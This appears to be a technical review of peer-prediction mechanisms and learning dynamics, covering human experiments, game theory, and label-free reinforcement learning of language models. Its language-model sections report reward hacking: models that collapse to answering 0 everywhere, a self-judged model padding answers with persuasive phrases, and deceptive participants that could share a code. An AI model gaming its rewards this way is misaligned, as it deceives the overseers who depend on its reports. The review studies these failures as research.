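| Highest for matching exactly two of three peers; unanimity is not an equilibrium | 4 | $0.91 | No game ended with everyone honest; 11% ended in near-random claims |
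| Similar, but unanimity is an equilibrium that pays only $0.15 | 4 | $0.50 | No game ended with everyone honest; under 2% ended with everyone claiming M&M's |
| Flat $0.90 | 1 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

Gao and colleagues inferred each player's strategy with a hidden Markov model, which estimates the unobserved strategy that best explains a series of claims. A simpler check of whether the claims fitted an equilibrium gave almost the same results.

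The replicator equation would predict the first two outcomes. Under the first payment table, if all dishonest peers always claim M&M's, honesty earns more than joining them only when at least 79% of peers are honest. About 16% of players started out honest. In the second version, the threshold for gummy bears is 85%, and 32% started out honest. Nearly all players who started out honest and then switched moved to gummy bears, which were slightly more common. Some said in the exit survey that they did this deliberately.

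The other two versions removed the reward for unanimity, but honesty still didn't spread. In the third version, a player with three honest peers would gain about $0.17 per round by being honest, but a player whose three peers claim at random would gain nothing, because both claims earn $0.81. More than half of the players used a nearly random strategy. Gao and colleagues suggest that these players may have been exploring because the payment table was hard to understand.

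In the fourth version, the incentive to be honest was tiny even if peers were honest. Based on the payments, a player with a gummy bear would expect $0.39 from admitting it and $0.37 from claiming M&M's. Because the bonus was an average over rounds, always claiming M&M's would cost only about one cent over the whole game. By the end, 26% of players were doing so. The result therefore shows little about how people respond to a substantial reward for honesty.

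The percentages of games also understate how honest individual players were, because one dishonest player stops a game from counting as honest. If two thirds of players were honest, as with flat pay, only about 20% of groups of four would be entirely honest. The share of individual players who were honest throughout is easier to compare. It was about 15% in the first version, 20% in the third and 16% in the fourth, still far below two thirds. However, the flat-pay players also didn't see anyone else's claims, so the payment rule may not account for the whole difference.

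### Counting cameras in a crowd

In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) got a more favourable result with a different task. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct answer was 34. Before counting, some workers read that such images contained 60 devices on average, a false hint meant to bias their answers. Others read that the average was 34.

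The experiment mainly tested the peer truth serum, which pays a worker for matching another worker's answer and pays more if few people would expect that answer. In the simplified version used here, a match close to the current average count earned one cent, and any other match earned six cents. The table gives the difference between the workers' average answer and 34.

| Bonus | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
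|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| For a "reasonable count" | 2.3 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| For matching another worker | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Peer truth serum | not run | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.2 | 11.7 | 8.2 |

With the false hint, the peer truth serum reduced the error from 5.6 to 0.8, statistically significantly better than no bonus (p = 0.009). Its advantage over a simple reward for matching was less certain (p = 0.06). The Bayesian truth serum, which also asks workers to predict other people's answers, did worst, and 28.5% of its workers found the task difficult, compared with 9% under the other schemes.

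The comparison with no bonus is less reliable than one would think from the p-value. Workers without a bonus received five cents, while those with one received a guaranteed cent plus any bonus they earned. When Faltings and colleagues offered a flat one cent, the error with the false hint was 2.8, half as large as with five cents. Without a hint, the error was 0.15, lower than with any bonus.

### Why the two experiments disagree

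Faltings and colleagues attribute the difference to the candy experiment being a repeated game that required no real effort. Repetition explains part of it. In the first candy version, about a third of players switched to always claiming M&M's after seeing what others did. But another third used that strategy from the beginning, so they found it from the payment table alone.

When honest answers take effort, honesty should be harder to sustain, but a bonus could be more useful if workers would otherwise not bother to count. Gao and colleagues similarly argue that when honesty is as easy as any other strategy, people may be honest without a bonus, and a bonus may only encourage them to look for a more profitable strategy. The camera workers, however, were already accurate without a bonus when they had no hint, and the peer truth serum helped mainly by countering the false hint.

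The opportunity to coordinate may matter more. The candy players had two possible answers and could watch each other converge on one. The camera workers had dozens of plausible answers, couldn't see anyone else's, and answered only once. The hint of 60 gave them an obvious number to agree on, but the peer truth serum paid little for reporting it. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Gao and colleagues proposed mixing players into new groups every round, which would weaken the effects of repeated play with the same people.

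The candy experiment is more relevant to what learners do, because the camera workers had no chance to learn from their payments. Neither study used correlated agreement, the mechanism in Feng and colleagues' theorem. With the candy signals, that mechanism would pay an honest pair 0.125 per round on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.69. After 20 rounds, around a quarter of honest players would have earned zero or less, so a test with people would probably need longer games.

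### A payment that doesn't depend on coordination

Under correlated agreement, an agent gains from reporting truthfully only if its partner is mostly truthful too. Kong's determinant-based mechanism, which Frongillo and colleagues also analysed, removes this dependence. In its simplest form, two agents report on four tasks, which the mechanism splits into two pairs. A pair of tasks scores 1 if both agents change their report between the two tasks and agree on each, −1 if both change but disagree on each, and 0 if either agent gives the same report twice. The payment is the product of the two scores.

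If Alice is honest and Bob always flips, the average score for each pair of tasks is negative, but the product of two negative averages is positive. In W2a, Alice therefore earns about 0.06 on average whether Bob is honest or always flips, and 0 if he always gives the same report. Truth is never worse than another fixed strategy, but flipping always earns as much as truth, so Alice has only a weak incentive to choose truth over flipping. Frongillo and colleagues found that when impressions follow a bell curve, the designer can't set the standard for "high", just as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

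*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a determinant-based reward to train language models that judge another model's answers. It proves that honest reporting maximises each judge's expected reward whatever the others do, given at least two judges, at least four tasks per round and some mild assumptions. It also proves that the models' regret per round shrinks to zero and that their final policies, not just their average behaviour over training, converge to a truthful equilibrium. In the simplest determinant mechanism, though, a judge that inverted every verdict would receive the same reward as an honest one. That kind of reward can't steer a model from inversion to honesty, so which of the two it learns would depend on where it starts or on some other part of its training.

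## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Developers often teach language models to reason by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The model writes a solution, a program rewards it if the final answer matches the answer key, and a learning algorithm makes rewarded solutions more likely. Majority-vote training needs no answer key. The model answers each question several times, the most common answer counts as correct, and every attempt that gives that answer earns a reward of 1. Zuo and colleagues proposed this method in 2025 under the name test-time reinforcement learning.

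### Eight attempts at one question

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question whose correct answer is 15. Five attempts give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 9. GRPO, a widely used learning algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The model then becomes more likely to repeat attempts with positive results and less likely to repeat those with negative ones.

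| Final answer | Attempts | Majority-vote reward | Resulting push | Push with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

The vote makes the correct answer less likely. Once all eight attempts agree, each earns a reward of 1, which equals the average, so the update is zero and the model stops learning from that question, whether its answer is right or wrong.

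Rewarding a language model for agreeing with itself is similar to output agreement, a mechanism that pays people for matching a peer. Here, though, the peers are other samples from the same model, and an update to the model changes all of them at once. Giving the same answer to every question therefore requires no coordination between separate agents.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse a simple version in which the reward is the probability of matching another sample. For one common type of update, training on a single question then follows the replicator equation:

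rate of change of p = p × (p − probability that two samples agree),

where p is the probability of a given answer. If three answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, two samples agree with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Only the first answer is above that, so it grows and the others shrink. Whichever answer leads at the start wins.

A model that settles on one answer per question can still be informative, because the answers differ between questions. If the leading answer is usually right, the model even becomes more accurate. A model that gives the same answer to every question is uninformative but earns the same full reward. Training on one question can push the model towards giving the same answer to others, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. When Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, to answer 64 multiple-choice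 questions with a single letter, it settled on the same letter for most of them.

### The model that answered 0

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on physics, chemistry and biology questions. The model attempted each question 16 times. All 16 attempts counted in the vote, but only the first eight were used for the update. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 updates.

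The paper includes two of the model's solutions from update 846. One question asks how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration. The model correctly calculates in its reasoning that this takes 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gives 0 as its final answer. The other question asks for the maximum speed of a wheel, and the model writes the right formula but again answers 0. Both solutions earned the full reward because every attempt ended in 0. The vote counts only final answers, so the reward didn't depend on whether they followed from the reasoning.

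The training curves for other models show a similar gap between reward and performance.

| Model | Training questions | Result of majority-vote training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Maths | Improved and remained stable |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | Improved |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Science | Improved, then collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | Reward rose sharply, then test performance fell |
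| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Maths | Reward rose while test performance fell |

Only the maths-specialised model resisted. Its developers had trained it on an extra trillion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical material. To test whether such training explained the result, Rahman and colleagues took the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model, and trained it on 52 billion tokens of maths text and then on 43,500 problems with fully reasoned solutions. Majority-vote training then improved the model, but not when the solutions left out the reasoning. As with the replicator populations, the outcome depended on the starting point.

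The successes may not last, though. The study's standard run was 496 updates long, just short of the point at which Qwen2.5-3B collapsed. Rewarding models for confidence instead of agreement was worse, causing a collapse in every setting, and after only about 200 updates in the maths-specialised model.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had anticipated the constant answer and gave 0 as their example. They proposed rewarding a solution when its intermediate steps already point to its own final answer rather than to the answers of other attempts. With this reward, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2% on a set of competition maths problems, against 51.8% for GRPO with an answer key. Because the comparison requires attempts with different answers, they added a bonus for unexpected reasoning steps to keep the attempts varied.

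### Why wrong votes can still help

Rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer often works well before it fails. In one run by Zuo and colleagues, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B over 64 attempts rose from 66.4% to 85.2% correct on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Some wrong majorities therefore became right, which could not happen if training on each question only reinforced the model's most common answer to it.

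*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains the improvement by the fact that all questions share the model's parameters. Each update combines the votes on many questions. At usual batch sizes, a question's own vote accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it, and the other questions account for the rest. A few wrong votes therefore do little harm unless they all push the model in the same direction. With 16 times as many questions, the shared effect of the correct votes grows 16-fold, while unrelated errors partly cancel and their sum grows only fourfold.

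To test this, they calculated the updates that votes and verified answers would produce in five models, using the same attempts for both. They compared the updates' directions by cosine, which is 1 if two updates point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for every model.

They also deliberately corrupted one model's verified labels. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, the corrected cosine stayed at about 1. When they flipped the same share by a rule that favoured short responses, it fell to 0.29, and at 31% the update pointed away from the correct direction. A tendency to answer 0 to everything is also a systematic error, so a larger batch would not cancel it.

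Wilson and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions for 20 updates, one with votes and one with verified answers. Single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with verified answers. The accuracy of the majority answer over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, but to 84.5% with verified answers. Still, after training on votes, the majority was correct on 13 of 66 hard test problems it had previously gotten wrong, about three times as many as random variation between samples would produce.

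These results are compatible with the collapse that Rahman and colleagues observed. Twenty updates of 256 questions drew about 5,000 questions from a training set of about 29,000, so few if any came up twice. In the experiments where collapse occurred, each update used 64 questions from a set of 1,024, so by update 500 the model had seen each question about 31 times. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to stop tracking verified answers when training revisits the same questions until their errors add up. They found that over nine updates, the errors already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Neither study varied the number of repetitions, so this explanation remains untested.

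### How much exploration prevents collapse

Exploration can prevent a model from settling on one answer. Hwang and Hwang use the term for anything in the reward or the training objective that keeps the model's answers spread out, and they calculated how strong it must be. In their simplest case, a question has n possible answers, and training pulls their probabilities towards an even spread with strength c. There are three regimes, with these boundaries for ten answers:

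- **c below 1/n, or 0.1.** The model almost always settles on the answer that was most common at the start.
- **c between 0.1 and 0.278.** The outcome depends on the starting point. Suppose c is 0.2 and all answers except the leading one are equally likely. If the leading answer starts below about 24%, it falls back to 10%. If it starts above that, it grows to about 76%.
- **c above n/(4(n − 1)), or 0.278.** The model always ends up with an even spread, even if it had already collapsed.

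Preventing collapse therefore takes less exploration than reversing it, and the least is needed early in training. The multiple-choice experiment supported the upper boundary, whose theoretical value is 0.243 with 16 attempts per question. When the researchers slowly increased c in collapsed models, the models in all four runs began to spread their answers again at or very near that value.

An even spread over all answers is as uninformative as a constant answer, so this kind of exploration has limited use. A bonus for rare answers can leave the model with a preference. The bonus equals a coefficient times −ln(share of attempts with that answer). If seven of eight attempts give the same answer, each of the seven receives 1 plus 0.13 times the coefficient, and the eighth receives 2.08 times the coefficient. The eighth therefore receives the larger reward once the coefficient exceeds 1/ln 7,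 or 0.514.

The timing of the bonus matters because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. In this group of eight, the division triples the advantage of agreeing. To break up a near-unanimous group, a bonus added after the division must therefore be about three times as large as one added before it, with a coefficient of at least 1.55. Preventing collapse from a varied start requires a slightly smaller coefficient, about 1.38.

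Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 updates. Without a bonus, the model settled on one answer for 66% to 79% of the problems where it had not already largely done so. With a bonus coefficient of 0.6 applied before the division, that share was less than 2% in all six runs. Applying the same coefficient after the division had almost no effect. They did not test whether a bonus could reverse a collapse that had already happened on these problems.

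The bonus prevented collapse, but single attempts were correct only 36.5% of the time with it, compared with 48.1% without it and 35.4% before training. With the bonus, the correct answer appeared among 32 attempts for 71% of problems, up from 56% without it. This helps if something else can pick out the right attempt. But when a separate model chose among the 32, its choice was correct 56.9% of the time with the bonus, 52.6% without it and 60.3% before training.

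The bonus also does not favor correct answers over wrong ones. In the one-question model, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their order, so a wrong answer that leads at the start stays ahead of the correct one. Correcting this requires information from outside the vote, such as a verifier's feedback or what the model learns from other questions.

### Rephrased questions, slower teachers and more judges

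*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) changes the source of the votes. In the first version, the model answers a question and a rephrased copy of it, and the majority answer to each serves as the answer key for the other. In the second, the votes come from a slowly updated copy of the model, called the teacher. A third version combines the two. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on competition maths. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, while AMC and AIME are competitions.

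| Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Rephrased questions | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |

Co-rewarding beat plain majority voting on three of the four tests and did slightly worse on AIME. Across models and maths tests, it scored on average 3.31% higher than other methods that don't use an answer key. Much of the large improvement on GSM8K probably came from learning the required answer format, since the untrained model already solved most problems on MATH-500, a harder test.

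The training curves were also more stable, but giving the same answer to every question remains an equilibrium. A model that answers 0 to every question also answers 0 to every rephrased one, and a slow teacher would eventually do the same. Subtracting the agreement between answers to different questions, as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule does for human graders, would remove the reward for a constant answer but would not correct a wrong majority on an individual question.

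Another approach replaces the vote with a judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) asks a language model whether an answer is correct and bases the reward on the probability it gives to "Yes". With Qwen3-4B-Base acting as its own judge, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as with an answer key. After much longer training, its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Its solutions had filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

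Adding three other models as judges and averaging the four rewards made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the model found phrases that most of the judges accepted. A small amount of outside information worked better. Accuracy stayed stable when Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in 10% of the prompts to the judge, and declined only slightly when they included it in 1%.

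### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to reward models for informative answers without an answer key. Several participant models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, first without seeing any other answer and then after seeing a second participant's. The second participant earns

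payment = ln(probability after seeing its answer) − ln(probability before).

If a participant's answer raises the probability from 1% to 4%, the participant earns ln 4 = 1.39. If the answer lowers the probability from 1% to 0.5%, the participant loses 0.69. A constant answer gives a well-informed expert no new information and earns 0. The expert doesn't need to know the right answer, so it can be much weaker than the participants.

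Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium if everyone has the same beliefs about how the answers are related, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher average reward. They also proved that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when the models have different beliefs, given enough participants and experts.

Neither theorem shows that training will lead to honesty. If all other participants give constant answers, nothing a participant writes helps to predict them, so every answer earns 0 and the uninformative equilibrium remains. Participants who all disguised their answers with the same reversible code would also earn as much as honest ones if the expert understood the code, just as two agents who both flip their reports earn as much as two honest agents.

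The training experiment started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that was less truthful because it had been trained on 50,000 deceptive answers. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, then produced answers that were scored using an expert model with only 135 million parameters. Finally, the less truthful model was trained on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair. It recovered most of its lost accuracy and did better than models trained on the ratings of an ordinary judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

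The recovered accuracy indicates that the trained model stayed informative, since a constant answer would not have been accurate. Models trained this way also earned higher payments when a different expert scored them. But the experiment was very unlikely to produce a drift towards constant answers. The researchers fixed the pairs in advance, so the payments didn't respond to changes in the model, and three of the four participants supplying answers were honest. In majority-vote training, by contrast, each update changes the votes that determine the next reward.

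The payments were a less reliable guide in some other tests. An honest Qwen2.5-3B earned more than a deceptive copy on 80% of questions when the expert had 360 million parameters, but an honest Qwen2.5-7B did so on only 44% when the expert was Qwen2.5-3B. Experts much weaker than the participants generally worked better. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and so depends more on what it reads. In a separate test, the correlation between payments and the correctness of answers was 0.19 with a 500-million-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one.

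Whether honest models earned more than deceptive ones also depended on how many participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, honest models earned more when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive models earned more when two or three were. With the 360-million-parameter expert, honest models still earned more when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Even then, a deceptive participant would on average have earned more if it alone had switched to honesty.

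## Mechanisms that rely on nobody playing weakly dominated strategies

Designers of some mechanisms rule out unwanted equilibria by showing that those equilibria require someone to play a weakly dominated strategy, meaning one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. A participant who thinks through the rules has no reason to use such a strategy. But a learner gets evidence against it only in situations where it does worse, and if those situations become rare, the learner may keep using it.

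### A threat that nobody has to carry out

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A reduced version has only two offers, and responders always accept the fair one. Payoff pairs list the proposer's payoff first.

| | Responder accepts low offers | Responder rejects low offers |
|---|---|---|
| Fair offer | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
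| Low offer | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Rejecting low offers is weakly dominated, because the responder loses 1 by doing so after a low offer and the strategy makes no difference after a fair one. A proposer who reasons backwards expects responders to accept a low offer, and so makes one. In another Nash equilibrium, the proposer makes a fair offer and the responder threatens to reject low ones. Backward induction rules this equilibrium out because the responder would lose by carrying out the threat.

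Let x be the share of proposers who make fair offers and y the share of responders who accept low ones. The replicator equations are

rate of change of x = x × (1 − x) × (2 − 3y)

rate of change of y = y × (1 − y) × (1 − x).

A low offer earns 3y on average, which is less than 2 if more than a third of responders reject it, and low offers then decline. Acceptance always grows, but it does so more slowly as low offers become rarer, because of the factor (1 − x).

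Suppose half of the proposers start out fair and 70% of responders reject low offers. A low offer then earns 0.9 on average, so proposers quickly switch to fair offers. The share of responders who accept low offers grows at about 0.1 per unit of time at first, but at only 0.025 once 90% of offers are fair and 0.0025 once 99% are. In the end all offers are fair, while about half of the responders would still reject a low one.

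An initial rejection rate above one third does not guarantee that fair offers win. If half of the responders reject low offers at the start and half of the proposers are fair, the share of fair offers rises to 59%, but by then only a third of responders still reject. Low offers then become more profitable than fair ones and take over. Under the equations, x/(y²(1 − y)) stays constant along every path, where x is the share of proposers who are fair and y is the share of responders who accept low offers. This gives the exact border between the two outcomes. Fair offers must start above 84% to win if half of the responders initially reject, but 43% is enough if 70% reject. Exactly one third of all possible starting points lead to fair offers.

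### Noise on both sides

The replicator equation lets low offers die out, which might seem to artificially protect responders' threat to reject them. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, therefore added noise. A small fraction of each population misreads the game and picks a strategy at random, so there are always some proposers who make low offers and some responders who lose money by rejecting them.

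Noise among responders has the opposite effect. If they choose at random, half of them reject, so a low offer earns only 1.5 on average. When noise on both sides is very small, only the ratio of responders' noise to proposers' noise matters. Gale and colleagues proved that, in this case, a stable outcome with fair offers survives if responders are more than about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. If they are ten times as noisy, about 47% of responders continue to reject low offers.

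They argue that responders will be noisier than proposers because people pay less attention when less is at stake. When nearly all offers are fair, a responder's policy on low offers hardly affects their earnings, whereas a proposer who switches to a low offer risks losing 2.

The full game had 40 units to divide, and responders differed in the smallest offer they would accept. Backward reasoning predicts an offer of 1. Starting with every strategy equally common, Gale and colleagues found the following long-run offers:

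| Responders' noise relative to proposers' | Offer out of 40 |
|---|---|
| At least ten times higher | 9 |
| Equal | 7 |
| Ten times lower | 2 or 3 |
| At least a hundred times lower | 1 |

When they let noise depend on how much was at stake, the offer was 9 in all 16 settings they tried. Even in the runs that eventually reached 1, offers first stayed at 7 or 9 for a while. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* connects these results to the two-offer version by finding a small game of the same kind inside the full one for each equilibrium that backward reasoning rules out.

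Gale and colleagues warn against taking the figure of 9 literally, because it depends on how the noisy players choose. In the reduced game, if a successful low offer earned the proposer 5 instead of 3, low offers would be profitable even if half of the responders rejected them, and evenly spread noise could no longer sustain the threat of rejection. The model also doesn't reproduce laboratory behavior, since the most common offer in the first experiment was half. Gale and colleagues suggest that people bring habits from everyday bargaining, where responders have more power, and so start in the region that leads away from the backward-reasoning outcome.

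The same model can also produce the outcome that backward reasoning predicts. In the best-shot game, one contribution is enough to provide a shared good. Whoever contributes gets 0.4 and the other gets 3.7, and if neither contributes, both get 0. The second mover's threat not to contribute makes the first mover contribute only if at least 89% of second movers would carry it out. Evenly spread noise can't keep the share that high. In experiments by Prasnikar and Roth, people reached the backward-reasoning outcome in this game but not in the ultimatum game.

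Weakly dominated strategies therefore survive in some games and not in others. *Evolutionary Selection against Iteratively Weakly Dominated Strategies* (Bernergård and Mohlin, 2019) gives conditions under which imitation removes them, and applies these conditions to price competition between two sellers and to first-price auctions.

### Sjöström's mechanism

A planner may want an outcome that depends on the participants' preferences, which they know about one another but the planner doesn't. Sjöström's 1994 mechanism can produce such outcomes for a wide range of economic goals. Participants sit in a circle, and each reports their own preferences and those of their two neighbours. Anyone whose report about a neighbour differs from the neighbour's own report gets nothing.

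A participant's report about themselves affects their payoff only if the others' reports are totally inconsistent, meaning that whenever two of them describe the same person, they disagree. In that case, the self-report determines which option the participant receives, and the options are chosen so that honesty gives a strictly higher payoff than some lies. Lying about oneself is therefore weakly dominated. Once everyone has discarded such lies, honesty about one's neighbours is strictly best.

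Cabrales and Ponti (2000), in *Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics*, asked whether learners would get there. They analysed an example with three players who share one unit of a good. Player 3 is either type 0, who ideally wants a third, or type 1, who wants half. The planner wants to give type 0 half and type 1 a third, so player 3 always prefers the split meant for the other type. Each player reports player 3's type. If the true type is 1, the payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are:

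| Reports of players 1 and 2 | Player 3 reports type 1 (true) | Player 3 reports type 0 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Both type 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0, 1/3 |
| Type 1 and type 0 | 1/3, 0, 1/2 | 0, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Type 0 and type 1 | 0, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 0, 1/3 |
| Both type 0 | 0, 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |

Honesty earns player 3 more only in the two middle rows, where players 1 and 2 disagree. But both try to match player 3, so they tend to end up agreeing, and player 3's incentive to be honest disappears.

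There are two sets of equilibria. In one, players 1 and 2 both report the truth, and player 3 does so at least half the time. In the other, players 1 and 2 both report type 0, and player 3 reports the truth at most 3/7 of the time. In this second set, player 3 always gets the half that the planner meant for type 0. Cabrales and Ponti proved that if every player starts by giving both reports positive probability, learning ends in one of these sets under any smooth rule that makes strategies with higher payoffs grow faster.

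Under the replicator equations, what the players learn depends on how honest they are at the start. If player 3 starts out honest 20% of the time, players 1 and 2 learn to lie when each starts below about 25%. For example, when all three start at 20%, players 1 and 2 end up always reporting type 0, while player 3 stops at about 32% honest. If player 3 starts at 10%, the other two must start above 74% for play to converge to truthful reporting.

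Learning can also reach the truthful set without making every player fully honest. If all three players start by telling the truth 50% of the time, players 1 and 2 become fully honest, but player 3 levels off at about 80%. In the other 20% of rounds, player 3 lies, and players 1 and 2 get nothing despite telling the truth.

Noise makes the false reports harder to sustain in this example. If random play is equally likely to produce either report, only the truthful outcome remains stable, although player 3 is then honest only about 72% of the time. If this holds for players 1 and 2 but player 3's random play can favor one report, the false outcome remains stable only when that random play is honest less than about 2.2% of the time.

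In the general mechanism, Cabrales and Ponti found a set of equilibria for every possible combination of preferences, true or false. Learners can settle in any of these sets if they start with enough weight on the corresponding reports. But players who always move towards the best reply to current play, however small its advantage, end up reporting truthfully as long as every report starts with some probability. This is because even a tiny chance of totally inconsistent reports makes honesty the best reply.

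### What groups of people learned

Cabrales and Ponti thought gradual learning was more realistic, partly because of a 1998 experiment by Chen and Tang in which rules that reinforce successful actions fitted people's behaviour better than a rule based on responding to past play. The experiment used mechanisms for public goods, such as a park that everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid for it. Each person would like the others to pay, so voluntary payments usually fund too little of the good.

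*Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (Healy, 2005) compared five public-goods mechanisms in 20 sessions, four for each mechanism. In each session, a fixed group of five students played 50 rounds. The students knew only their own preferences, but they could use a calculator to see what different choices would earn. The efficient amount of the public good was about 4.8 units.

| Mechanism | Rule | Result |
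|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contribution | Each person pays for the units they add | Settled near its equilibrium, which provides only 1 unit |
| Proportional tax | People request units and split the cost equally | No consistent convergence |
| Groves–Ledyard | As above, plus a penalty for departing from the others' average request | Settled near its efficient equilibrium |
| Walker | A person's price per unit depends on the difference between two neighbours' requests | No consistent convergence; people often ended up with less than they started with |
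| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | People report how they value the good, and truth is weakly dominant | 54% of reports fully truthful; the most efficient of the five |

The last mechanism belongs to the same family as the second-price auction, and truthful reporting is only weakly dominant in both. By the final ten rounds, 59% of reports were truthful, but three of the 20 participants never reported truthfully. Most of the false reports cost the participants nothing. Participants reported two numbers, a and b, to describe their preferences, with y units worth b·y − a·y² to them. If truthfully reporting a = 1 and b = 34 would lead to 5 units, reporting a = 2 and b = 44 would lead to the same quantity and the same payment. Healy used the others' average reports over the previous five rounds to draw the line of such costless false reports, and half of the untruthful reports lay within 1.3 degrees of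 it.

In Healy's model, people choose a best reply to a single forecast of what others will do. Many reports can tie against one forecast, so best replies did not lead everyone to report truthfully. Cabrales and Ponti's players give some probability to every possible action, which breaks the ties. Telling the truth also becomes the only best reply in Healy's mechanism for someone who considers several forecasts possible.

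Strict incentives seem to encourage truthful reporting. Healy describes an experiment by Cason and colleagues with two versions of this kind of mechanism. About half of the pairs played the truthful equilibrium when truth was only weakly dominant, while 81% reported truthfully when it was strictly dominant. The two versions also differed in other ways, including whether people decided on a whole project or an amount.

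### How much supermodularity explains

A game is supermodular if each player gains more from raising their action when others raise theirs. Best replies then move in the same direction, which keeps players from repeatedly overshooting in opposite directions. Healy proved that if such a game has only one equilibrium, players who reply to the average of recent rounds will converge to it from any starting point.

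In Healy's experiment, the Groves–Ledyard mechanism was supermodular when the penalty parameter exceeded 80, and Healy set it to 100. If the other four people each request one more unit, a participant's best reply rises by between 0.17 and 0.88 units, depending on their preferences, so deviations from equilibrium shrink from round to round. Under Walker's mechanism, the same change lowers the best reply by 4 units. If everyone starts 1 unit above equilibrium and best-responds to the previous round, their requests move to 4 units below equilibrium and then towards 16 above, until they hit the limits on requests.

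Chen and Tang's results fit this account. Over 100 rounds, groups converged far better under Groves–Ledyard with a penalty parameter of 100 than with a parameter of 1, and Walker's mechanism did worst. *Supermodular mechanism design* (2010) points out that the high parameter values that worked well in such experiments make the mechanism supermodular. But a higher penalty also makes mistakes reduce payoffs more, which Chen and Tang also considered important. Experiments that vary only the penalty can't separate the two explanations.

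Play can also converge without supermodularity. Under voluntary contribution, people's best reply is to give less when others give more, yet play converged because giving nothing was strictly dominant for four of the five participants. In Healy's setting, a different condition guarantees that best replies converge under Groves–Ledyard whenever the penalty parameter exceeds 30, well below the level needed for supermodularity.

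With several equilibria, supermodularity doesn't determine which one learners reach. The stag hunt, for example, is supermodular, but most starting points lead to hare.

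## Second-price auctions between no-regret bidders

In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is only weakly dominant, as truth-telling was in the mechanism that Healy tested. The textbook proof that no bid does better than one's value also shows which false bids do just as well.

Let v be a bidder's value and m the highest rival bid. Bidding b instead of v changes the result only if m lies between b and v. The bidder then wins at a loss of m − v if b is above v, or misses a profit of v − m if b is below v. A learner therefore gets evidence against an untruthful bid only in auctions where m lies in that range.

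### Two bidders with fixed values

Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a long series of these auctions between two agents that used multiplicative weights. The item was always worth 1 to one agent and 0.5 to the other. Neither agent could bid above its value, and after each auction both updated the weights of all their possible bids.

At first, both agents bid almost uniformly at random. The high bidder soon learned to bid above 0.5 every time, and its bids ended up evenly spread between 0.5 and 1. The low bidder's bids stayed spread between 0 and 0.5, with higher bids somewhat more common. The high bidder therefore won almost every auction at an average price of about 0.27, instead of the 0.5 it would have paid if both had bid truthfully.

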